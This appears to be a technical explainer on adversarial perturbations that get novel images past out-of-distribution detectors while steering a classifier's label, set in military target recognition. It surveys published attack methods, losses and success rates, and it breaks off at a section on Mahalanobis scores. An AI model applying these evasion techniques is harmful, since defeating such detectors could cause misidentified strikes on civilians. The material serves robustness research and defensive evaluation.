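# Adversarial inputs that fool out-of-distribution detectors and classifiers together

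## What does an out-of-distribution detector do in target recognition?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds military objects in radar, infrared or optical images and labels each one by type. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector safeguards this software by scoring how closely each image resembles the training data and withholding the label when the score is too low. Someone who can alter the image, or the object in front of the sensor, may try to fool both the software and the detector, so that an unfamiliar object passes as familiar and receives a wrong label with high confidence. Opponents have a clear motive to do this in ATR, but most research on the problem uses ordinary photographs.

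Much of the ATR literature concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in 1993. A pre-screening stage throws out ground that plainly holds no target. A discrimination stage then drops false alarms caused by natural clutter, and a classification stage gives the type of whatever is left. A farm tractor is a compact metal vehicle and may well survive the first two stages. ATR engineers call such objects confusers, and *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) treats their rejection as a test of its own. (In this field "detection" usually means finding objects in a scene, which is a different job from the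 OOD detector's.)

### Confidence on unfamiliar objects

Suppose the classification stage is a neural network with three classes: tank, personnel carrier and missile launcher. It has no output for "none of these", so a tractor must come out as one of the three. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, f₃ into positive numbers that add up to one:

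pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The class with the largest p becomes the label, and that p is the confidence. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the logits can produce a confidence near 100%. If the launcher logit is one point above both rivals, the confidence is 58%. With a lead of five points, it is 98.7%. The calculation compares the three classes only with each other, so a tractor that resembles neither a launcher nor a tank can still be labeled a launcher with very high confidence if it looks slightly more like a launcher.

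Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result for networks built from ReLU units, which are very common. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues could still produce high-confidence images with the same technique.

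Military testing has also revealed overconfidence. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson described it as "confidently wrong". An earlier account of the same test, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, reports that the drop in accuracy followed a subtle change in conditions. The test is therefore an example of misplaced confidence, but it didn't involve an object from an unknown class or an attack on the program.

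### The score and the threshold

An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(x) ≥ τ, the system treats x as in-distribution, meaning the kind of input it was trained on, and outputs the classifier's label. Otherwise it treats x as novel. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system then abstains. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, envision a warning or a human decision, and Hein and colleagues mention using a second sensor. A human may review accepted inputs too. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said that an operator makes the final strike decision, but when the detector accepts an image, the operator receives the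 label without a warning.

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that familiar images tend to get even higher confidence than unfamiliar inputs such as noise, so ranking images by confidence can be useful even where the percentage is not.

The energy score is computed directly from the logits, so it keeps their overall level, which softmax discards. In the convention where high means familiar, it is log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). For example, a real launcher with logits 12, 7 and 7 and a tractor with logits 6, 1 and 1 would both get a confidence of 98.7%, because the gaps between their logits are identical, but their energy scores would be about 12.0 and 6.0. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pair, measured on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs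 in ten classes. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

A third kind of score measures distance in feature space, where the features are the numbers inside the network just before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes the average features μ of each training class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features spread around those averages. For an input with features h, the score is the largest value over the classes of −(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This score can catch an image that lies deep on the launcher side of the boundary between launchers and tanks, which is enough for high confidence, but is far from every launcher in the training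 set.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector, and these can give different impressions of how well it works. Suppose a detector scores 20 images of known vehicles. One scores 0.50, one scores 0.70, and the other eighteen score between 0.85 and 0.99. Five images of tractors score 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores above a random novel one. The 20 vehicles and five tractors form 100 pairs. The vehicle at 0.50 scores above two tractors, the one at 0.70 scores above three, and the other eighteen score above all five. The vehicle therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 90 = 95 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 95%. Random scores would give 50%. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of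 familiar ones. Accepting 19 of the 20 vehicles puts the threshold at 0.70. Two of the five tractors score above that, so FPR95 is 40%.

Now let an attacker raise the tractors' scores while the vehicles and the threshold stay put.

| The five tractors | Scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30 to 0.80 | 95% | 40% |
| Pushed just past the threshold | 0.72 each | 90% | 100% |
| Pushed above every known vehicle | 0.995 each | 0% | 100% |

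In the middle row, the detector accepts every tractor, yet AUROC has barely changed. An attacker only needs to pass the threshold and gains nothing at the detector by going further, so a detector can keep a respectable AUROC under attack while failing completely at the threshold an operator would use. AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently even without an attack. Liu and colleagues found that, with photographs of textures as the novel inputs, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (85% against 89%).

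The names of the errors vary between papers. Many authors count "familiar" as the positive answer, so they call accepting a novel input a false positive and report its rate as the false positive rate (FPR). Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, count "novel" as positive, so they report the same error, a novel input accepted at the 95% setting, as a false negative.

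Both figures also depend on which novel inputs the tester picks. Inkawhich used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types, training on seven types at a time and holding out three as novel. With 25 labelled images per type, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 82% on the held-out vehicles. On handwritten digits, which look nothing like radar images, it gave 22%, far below chance, meaning that the digit scored higher than a vehicle of a known type in about 78% of pairings. Outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images (here mostly ships) to the training data and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on them, raised the AUROC to 96% on the digits but only to 84% on the held-out vehicles. The novel objects most similar to the known classes were now the hardest to reject, and those are presumably the ones that matter most on a battlefield.

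Setting the threshold is also difficult. In radar work, the right cut-off between known and unknown changes with the number and type of unknown classes, according to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024). A developer can guarantee that the detector accepts roughly 95% of familiar vehicles by using data on those vehicles alone, but the share of novel vehicles it wrongly accepts depends on objects the developer may never have seen.

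### Attacks on the score

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to produce a particular wrong output. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual budget applies to each pixel separately, so with ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can range from 92 to 108. The limit is meant to preserve the picture's content, so that a picture of a tractor still shows a tractor after the change.

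The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark for testing defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Against a detector, one step looks like this:

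xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ)) )

The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. The attacker moves each pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. With α = 2, the pixel at 100 could reach 108 in four steps, and a fifth step to 110 would be cut back to 108. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times and keeps the result. Reversing the sign lowers the score, and replacing S with the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, makes the same procedure attack the label.

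Computing that gradient takes white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and any defences around it. Sehwag and colleagues also consider a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, and who estimates the gradient from many queries. Mądry and colleagues also discuss transfer attacks, where the attacker knows roughly how the target is built and trained, and prepares the perturbation without querying it, typically on a substitute model. For a fielded ATR system, a captured unit might give an opponent nearly white-box access. Without one, using a substitute seems more realistic.

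*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish two directions of attack. In an outlier attack, a small change to a mailbox makes the detector accept it, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, a small change to a real stop sign makes the detector reject it, and the car does not stop.

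An outlier attack makes a targeting system accept the tractor as a missile launcher. The result could be a strike on a civilian vehicle, a weapon wasted on a decoy, or a false count of the enemy's forces. An inlier attack makes the system reject an image of a real launcher, which may then go unnoticed. If an operator reviews the rejected images, the attack may cause only a delay, although enough rejections would overwhelm the reviewers. The outlier attack is more troubling in one respect, because it removes the warning that would have prompted a closer look.

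Chen and colleagues perturb inputs to fool only the detector, without controlling the label the classifier assigns. A joint attack is an outlier attack that also controls the label, so the attacker decides whether the tractor is classified as a launcher or a tank. Sehwag and colleagues point out that novel inputs already get wrong labels without an attack, but an attack lets the attacker choose the label and raise the classifier's confidence. In their example, the classifier labeled unaltered novel images as trucks, ships, horses and frogs, with a mean confidence of 0.53. After the attack, it labeled all of them as cats with a confidence of 1.00.

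### Natural novelty and deliberate deception

An ordinary tractor and one that someone has altered to fool the sensor are both novel inputs, but the altered one poses a second problem because it is also adversarial. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of both fields, describe an unknown class as a change in the meaning of the data and an adversarial perturbation as a change in its appearance. Most researchers have worked on only one of these problems. Zhou and colleagues make the same division in their requirements for radar target recognition, where they list handling novel categories under adaptability and withstanding adversarial perturbations and jamming under robustness.

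An ordinary benchmark draws novel images at random from a collection and estimates the probability that S(x) ≥ τ. Under attack, the relevant quantity is the probability that some change δ within the budget gives S(x + δ) ≥ τ. This probability is at least as large as the benchmark figure and may be far larger, because only one of the permitted changes has to work.

An opponent can succeed more often by choosing which objects to use, without altering any pixels. Two of the five invented tractors passed unaltered, with scores of 0.75 and 0.80. An opponent who can find out which two, by querying the system or a decent substitute, will use only those, so the benchmark's 40% doesn't show how often the opponent will succeed.

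Testing on more randomly drawn images steadily improves the estimate of the ordinary error rate. Chen and colleagues note that a PGD test, however, gives only a lower bound on the error under attack, because nobody can try every permitted change. A better search may find a successful attack that PGD missed.

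## How can one change to an input fool both the classifier and the detector?

Suppose an attacker has an image x of a tractor and wants the targeting system to report a missile launcher. Call the launcher class T. In a joint attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions at once, without moving any pixel by more than ε:

label(x + δ) = T and S(x + δ) ≥ τ

The difficulty of fooling both depends largely on how the detector computes S. If S is the classifier's own confidence, the two conditions are nearly the same. If S comes from the classifier's features or from a separate network, the attacker has to target both conditions, but gradient methods can still satisfy them.

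### Any label or a chosen label

An outlier attack only has to meet the condition on S, because any label the classifier can give a tractor is wrong. Meeting the condition on the label as well lets the attacker choose which wrong label the operator sees.

Without that control, the labels can be very uneven. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Among the noise images it classified with more than 50% confidence, the network labeled about half as frogs and none as trucks, ships or airplanes. Trying more noise would not have helped an attacker who needed the truck label. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved the noise images one step along the gradient of the truck probability, the network classified every one as a truck. Airplane was the hardest class to produce, and about one attempt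 in four succeeded.

Researchers have tested different versions of the goal. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) attacks only the detector, as Chen and colleagues do. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) raises the classifier's confidence in whichever class is easiest. Sehwag and colleagues choose the class in advance, partly because an "untargeted" attack normally means getting any label except the true one, and a novel image has no true label. Even they report the detector's miss rate in one set of tests and the rate of chosen labels in another.

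### When the score is the classifier's confidence

Suppose the detector's score S is the maximum softmax probability and its threshold is 0.95. If the attacker raises the launcher probability to 0.96, no other class can have more than 0.04, so the classifier labels the image "launcher". S is also 0.96, so the detector accepts the image. Sehwag and colleagues make this argument in general terms: an attack that produces a confident wrong label also gets past a confidence-based detector, so the attacker doesn't have to target the detector separately. With this score, reaching the threshold guarantees the wrong label if the threshold is above 0.5. At a lower threshold, another class could still be ahead when the launcher probability reaches it, and the attacker would have to raise that probability a little further.

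In practice the attacker runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_T, which falls towards zero as the probability of the target class approaches one. Sehwag and colleagues also use a loss based on the logits:

max( maxᵢ≠T fᵢ − f_T, −κ )

This loss falls until the target logit exceeds every other logit by κ, then stays flat. With κ = 0, the attack can stop as soon as the label changes, perhaps at a confidence barely above 50% with two classes, and the detector would reject the result. To guarantee 95% confidence, the gap between the target logit and the next highest must be at least 2.9 with two classes and 5.1 with ten. An evaluator who sets κ too low will change many labels but wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

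Some detectors adjust the confidence before using it. ODIN, which Sehwag and colleagues tested, slightly alters the input and divides all the logits by a large constant (1,000 in their tests) before computing the softmax. This changes the scale of the score, but raising the target logit still raises the score, so it still serves both of the attacker's aims.

With the energy score, an attack can raise the classifier's confidence without getting the input past the detector. Take the tractor with logits 6, 1 and 1, which has a confidence of 98.7% and an energy score of about 6.0, and suppose the detector requires a score of at least 10. An attack on the label could push the two losing logits down to −4. Confidence would rise to 99.99%, but the energy score would stay at about 6.0 and the detector would still reject the tractor. If the attacker instead raises the launcher logit from 6 to 10,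 the tractor passes the detector and is still labeled a launcher. A single change can therefore fool both the classifier and the detector, but the attacker has to include the energy score in the objective.

Even when the detector uses a confidence score, an attacker can fool it without choosing the label. Chen and colleagues attack such detectors by minimising the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Low entropy means that one class has nearly all the probability, but it can be any class.

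### A linear example

It may seem odd that a change too small to alter the content of a picture can move the confidence so far. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it by adding up many small effects. Consider a classifier with two classes, launcher and tank, and no hidden layers. The difference between its logits is

d(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each pixel value. The attacker raises a pixel where its weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative, each time by the full ε. Every pixel then pushes d in the same direction, and the total change is ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

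A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Let m be 0.05, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be 8/255. The logit difference then rises by

(8/255) × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

If the classifier was initially undecided about the tractor, with d = 0 and a confidence of 0.50, it now reports a launcher with a confidence of 0.99, and a detector with a threshold of 0.95 accepts the image. A budget of 5/255 would have been enough, since a confidence of 0.95 requires a difference of only 2.9. In a real image the gain is a little smaller, because very dark or very bright pixels cannot always move the full distance. To get a tank instead, the attacker reverses the sign of every pixel change and reaches the same confidence of 0.99.

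Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in d is about 0.09, which leaves the confidence within about two percentage points of 50%. A detector can therefore work well with a noisy sensor and still fail against an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than 8/255.

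The formula ε · m · n is only a rough guide for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around each image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions. The network's output also changes slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict the confidence of a real ATR network. PGD doesn't depend on the formula, because it recomputes the gradient at every step and can adjust as the slope changes.

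### Regions far from the training data

In the example, nothing in the classifier's training required it to have low confidence on the tractor after the attack. Ordinary training directly penalises wrong outputs only on the training images, so the network's output for a tractor is a by-product of the boundaries it learned between launchers, tanks and carriers.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues about scaled-up inputs shows how badly this can turn out. It also covers ReLU networks with the usual convolutional and pooling layers. The proof follows the straight line that αx traces as the factor α grows. Each of the network's linear regions is convex, so the line can never re-enter a region it has left, and with finitely many regions it must end up in one for good. There, each logit has the form

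fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest vₖ · x gains on all the others in proportion to α. Suppose the launcher logit gains 0.2 on each of two rivals for every unit of α, and the constants aₖ are equal. The confidence is 38% at α = 1, 79% at α = 10 and above 99.9% at α = 50.

The theorem has three conditions:

- No region may have two classes with identical weights v. Hein and colleagues consider this very mild, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.
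- The result holds for almost every x. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest gain.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit, which pixel values cannot.

Hein and colleagues tested how much the last condition matters. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the allowed range. When they clipped the pixels to that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

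This overconfidence far from the training data is a different weakness from the one a small perturbation exploits. Scaling moves the input a long way, without any search, to whichever class scores highest in that direction, whereas a joint attack searches within ε of a given picture for a change that produces a chosen class. A network may have low confidence on every input very far from its training data and still have high confidence on some inputs close to an ordinary picture of a tractor, and the theorem doesn't establish how close those inputs are. Meinke and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately, with one proof about confidence far from the data and another about confidence very close to each novel image.

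Another experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that a network can have low confidence at one point and high confidence at points around it. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and also trained it to give low confidence on random noise. Its mean confidence on new noise images was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then searched around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, using a large budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the mean confidence rose to 98.5%. The altered images still looked like noise.

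### When the score uses the classifier's features

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance has some protection against the scaling problem, because an input far from the training data will usually have features far from every class average. An attacker who only raises the launcher probability may also fail to fool this detector, since high confidence does not guarantee that the features are close to a class average.

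The usual answer is to put both aims into one joint loss and minimise it with PGD:

L(x + δ, T) − λ S(x + δ)

Here L is the cross-entropy for the target class and λ is the weight given to the detector's score. The attacker can compute the gradient of S because the features, like the logits, are functions of the pixels. The same changes often improve both terms. Moving the tractor's features towards the average for launchers shrinks the distance, and the classifier normally labels features near that average as a launcher.

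*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests this loss on CIFAR-10 with heavily altered images. When the loss had no distance term, the Mahalanobis detector caught every attacked image. With a very small λ, it caught none, and the attack on the classifier still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used, failed in the same way. The attacker apparently needed to know that the system measured distances between features, but did not need to know the class averages it used.

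Choosing λ can be harder than this. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that an attack that optimizes a weighted sum can use up its budget on a condition the image already meets. They call this perturbation waste. As an invented example, suppose the detector accepts squared distances up to 10, so τ = −10, and the attacker could reach any of three altered images of the tractor.

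| Outcome for the altered tractor | L | S | Joint loss, λ = 0.001 | Joint loss, λ = 0.1 | Joint loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, but labelled a tank | 1.20 | −4 | 1.204 | 1.60 | **5.20** |
| Accepted and labelled a launcher | 0.10 | −8 | 0.108 | **0.90** | 8.10 |
| Labelled a launcher, but rejected | 0.01 | −20 | **0.030** | 2.01 | 20.01 |

The lowest loss in each column is in bold. Only λ = 0.1 leads to the image the attacker wants. With λ = 1, the search selects a tractor that passes the detector by a wide margin but doesn't get the label the attacker wants. With λ = 0.001, it selects one that easily gets that label but is rejected by the detector. A tester who tried only those two values might report that the detector had survived a joint attack. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the best λ can change during the search, so in the worst case no single value works throughout.

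### When the detector is a separate network

If the detector is a second network with its own weights, raising the classifier's confidence does not necessarily affect it. The attacker has to fool both networks, and each network's output depends on the pixels in a complicated way. The best-known methods come from research on a related problem, in which the detector is meant to catch adversarial perturbations of familiar images rather than novel objects.

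Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, solved it by merging the two networks into one function. They kept the classifier's N logits and added an output for "rejected", equal to

(D(x) + 1) × the largest classifier logit

where D(x) is positive when the detector objects to the input. Say the classifier's logits are 6, 1 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra output is 9 and "rejected" wins. If D is −0.5, the extra output is 3 and the launcher wins with 6. (This works as long as the largest logit is positive.) An ordinary targeted attack on the merged function now has to defeat both networks, since the launcher can only win if the detector has no objection.

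In tests against a separate detector, the attack succeeded every time. On handwritten digits, the average change, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it. On CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. The result was similar against a defence that builds the detector into the classifier as an additional class. An input that this classifier labels as a launcher cannot also be labelled "adversarial", so the attacker needs no special loss function.

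The linear example suggests why the extra condition need not prevent an attack. Suppose the detector has its own 3,072 weights, also of magnitude 0.05, and their signs match the classifier's on half of the pixels. The attacker moves those 1,536 pixels in the direction that helps with both networks and leaves the others alone. Each network's output then moves by about 2.4, half of the earlier 4.8. Because the classifier's confidence is not the detection score, it no longer has to reach 95%, so the smaller change may be enough to produce the label the attacker wants.

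Progress is harder when fooling the classifier and fooling the detector require opposite changes to most pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues observe that each step towards the desired label can then undo the last step towards passing the detector. Their selective gradient descent works on the label whenever it is wrong and on the detector whenever the label is right. Their other method also removes the part of each step that would affect the other network. Suppose an image has just two pixels, and that the direction (1, 0) improves the label score fastest while (−0.6, 0.8) improves the detector's score fastest. A step of length one along (1, 0) improves the label score by 1 but worsens the detector's score by 0.6. Removing the part that affects the detector leaves the step (0.64, 0.48), which improves the label score by 0.64 and, as long as steps are small, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

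These methods should carry over to OOD detectors, since the attacker only has to replace one score with another. It is less clear how large a perturbation budget they would need. Carlini and Wagner, and Bryniarski and colleagues, both started with familiar images, which the detector would have accepted before the attack. The detector would already reject an unfamiliar object such as a tractor, so the attacker has to overcome a real difference in the object as well as hide the perturbation.

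### Why attacking only the classifier is a weak test

Many evaluations attack the classifier and then check whether the detector notices. For example, *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) discusses the robustness of post-hoc detectors in terms of attacks designed to fool classifiers. A detector that fails such a test is weak, but one that passes may only have faced attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

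The result can then depend on the choice of score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a PGD attack on the classifier alone, at 8/255, and measures how well several scores separate clean images from attacked ones. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 2.3%, because the attack had given the wrong labels extremely high confidence. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88%. The attack had no term for distance, so this result doesn't show that distance is a robust score. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* shows that a small term can be enough to defeat it.

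Azizmalayeri and colleagues used familiar images to compare the two kinds of attack on the same systems. One of the systems was OSAD, a defence that its designers had tested only against attacks on the classifier.

| System and target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OSAD, classifier attacked | 42% | 81% |
| OSAD, detector attacked | 78% | 54% |
| ATD, classifier attacked | 62% | 92% |
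| ATD, detector attacked | 85% | 84% |

ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence. In both systems, each attack mainly damaged the part it targeted. OSAD's detector looked usable under the classifier attack but was close to guessing under the detector attack. A likely reason is that these were inlier attacks, which fool a detector by making a familiar image look novel, whereas an attack on the classifier tends to produce a confident label, which detectors often treat as a sign of familiarity. Fooling the detector also left most of the labels correct, so testing either attack alone doesn't measure what a joint attack could do.

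Bryniarski and colleagues found a wider gap with a defence that plants "honeypots" in the classifier, patterns meant to lure attackers into changes that are easy to recognise. A simple one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector still separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 99.4%. Their own attack, which they designed with the detector in mind, evaded it almost every time.

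An adaptive test has to target the score that the system actually uses. *HALO* (2025) says that an attacker facing an OOD detector based on softmax confidence should push a novel image's class probabilities away from an even spread, and that other scores call for other objectives. Meinke and colleagues optimised the final detection score directly for every system they compared, and found two earlier defences much less robust than previously claimed. Those defences train the network to give nearly constant output around novel images, so even with the right score the gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves PGD no direction to move in. Meinke and colleagues therefore started the search from several points, including a reduced-contrast version of each image, and added a black-box search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

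## How often do attacks on detectors succeed in digital tests?

In a digital test, researchers alter an image file and feed it straight to the network, so the perturbation reaches the network exactly as computed. With white-box access, they can get most novel images past an unprotected OOD detector. In recent tests with a perturbation budget of 8/255, such detectors accepted more than 99% of the altered images. Success rates vary more when the attacker can't see the model or when the detector's gradients are uninformative.

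Most of these tests record only whether the detector accepts the altered image, not the label the classifier gives it. They therefore measure outlier attacks, and joint attacks have been tested much less.

### Detectors that rely on confidence

In 2019 Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, the adjusted confidence score from the previous section. The other was a confidence-calibrated classifier, a network that also trains on artificial images from a generator and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. Both detectors had thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The attack used 100 steps of white-box PGD and aimed at a randomly chosen class. The table gives the share of altered novel images that each detector accepted.

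| Source of the novel images | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Random internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

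Without an attack, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the images from each source. Under attack at 16/255, it let through nearly everything except noise. That exception seems to come from the DenseNet network rather than ODIN, because close to 100% of the altered noise images passed when Sehwag and colleagues used a wide residual network instead. Testing only noise on the DenseNet would therefore have made ODIN look robust.

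The confidence-calibrated classifier did better, but an attack at 8/255 still raised its miss rate to about 47% on both datasets, from 16.5% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 11.7% on unaltered VOC12 ones. Doubling the budget added almost nothing, and even with no limit on the budget, the miss rate did not approach 100%. A successful change must exist in the unlimited case, because the attacker could turn the novel image into a copy of a familiar one that the detector accepts. PGD must therefore have failed to find it. Sehwag and colleagues suspect gradient masking, meaning that the network produces uninformative gradients. These miss rates show how well this particular search worked, and a better one might do more damage.

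These figures don't cover which label the classifier assigned. In a separate test on the wide residual network, Sehwag and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the target and measured the network's average confidence in it. For unaltered ImageNet pictures, the average was between 0.01 and 0.29, depending on the class. After the attack it was at least 0.99 for every class, and the same was true of the other four sources, including noise. A detector that only required a softmax confidence of 0.95 would have accepted most of these images with the label the attacker had picked. The test included no detector, but it is good evidence that a joint attack works against the simplest kind.

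### Smaller budgets and newer scores

A careful viewer may notice a change with a budget of 16/255, so it matters how quickly detectors fail at smaller budgets. Stoica and colleagues measured this in 2026 as a baseline for their own defence. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and drew novel images from six datasets, including other small photographs, house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. They used a white-box PGD attack with 40 steps that followed the gradient of the score itself.

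Two of the five scores in the table, GEN and fDBD, are recent. GEN is a generalised measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability across classes. fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, on the theory that novel inputs tend to lie closer to them. Each cell gives the share of altered novel images that the detector accepted (FPR95), followed by the detector's AUROC.

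| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.6% / 57.8% | 99.3% / 25.1% | 99.99% / 3.8% |
| Energy | 93.8% / 55.2% | 99.3% / 22.9% | 99.99% / 3.2% |
| GEN | 93.1% / 56.9% | 99.3% / 24.1% | 99.99% / 3.5% |
| ODIN | 93.2% / 52.6% | 98.8% / 25.9% | 99.98% / 5.6% |
| fDBD | 79.0% / 69.5% | 96.0% / 43.5% | 99.6% / 17.9% |

At 8/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 3.76%, so an altered novel image scored above a familiar one in about 96% of pairings. If an operator rejected suspiciously high scores, an attacker who knew of that rule could stop altering the image as soon as it passed the ordinary threshold. At 2/255, every AUROC was still above 50%, even though four of the five detectors already accepted more than 90% of the altered images.

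The choice of score made some difference at 2/255 but very little at 8/255. The same was true of adding PRO, which perturbs each input to lower its score because novel inputs tend to lose more confidence than familiar ones. Adding PRO to fDBD cut the share of accepted images from 79% to 62% at 2/255, but the share with PRO was 99.5% at 8/255. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, all five scores in the table accepted at least 99.7% of images at 8/255.

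Chen and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, which allows each pixel to change by one brightness level. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, a detector based on softmax confidence accepted 52% of novel images before the attack and 99.98% after it. Outlier exposure, which adds training on ordinary novel images, cut the rate to 4.5% without an attack but gave no visible protection under attack, when the rate rose to 99.99%.

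These numbers look worse than those in the table above, although the budget was smaller. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues also altered the familiar images to make them look novel. The detector therefore faced outlier and inlier attacks at once, and its AUROC for softmax confidence fell to 10%. The two tests also used different networks and novel images, which may contribute to the gap.

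Their results on photographs of German traffic signs are a partial exception. Softmax confidence failed there too, with the share of novel images accepted rising from 1.1% to 97.6%. With outlier exposure, the share rose only from 0.02% to 26%, and AUROC stayed at 96%. Traffic signs are much less varied than the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, which might make novel images easier to distinguish from familiar ones. The budget was also tiny, and accepting 26% of novel images would still be a serious weakness if an opponent could choose which images to use.

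### One score for both novelty and attacks

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score as a single way to detect both novel inputs and adversarial attacks. If the score worked against a deliberate attacker, developers of an ATR system would need only one detector to catch both the novel tractor and the perturbation on it.

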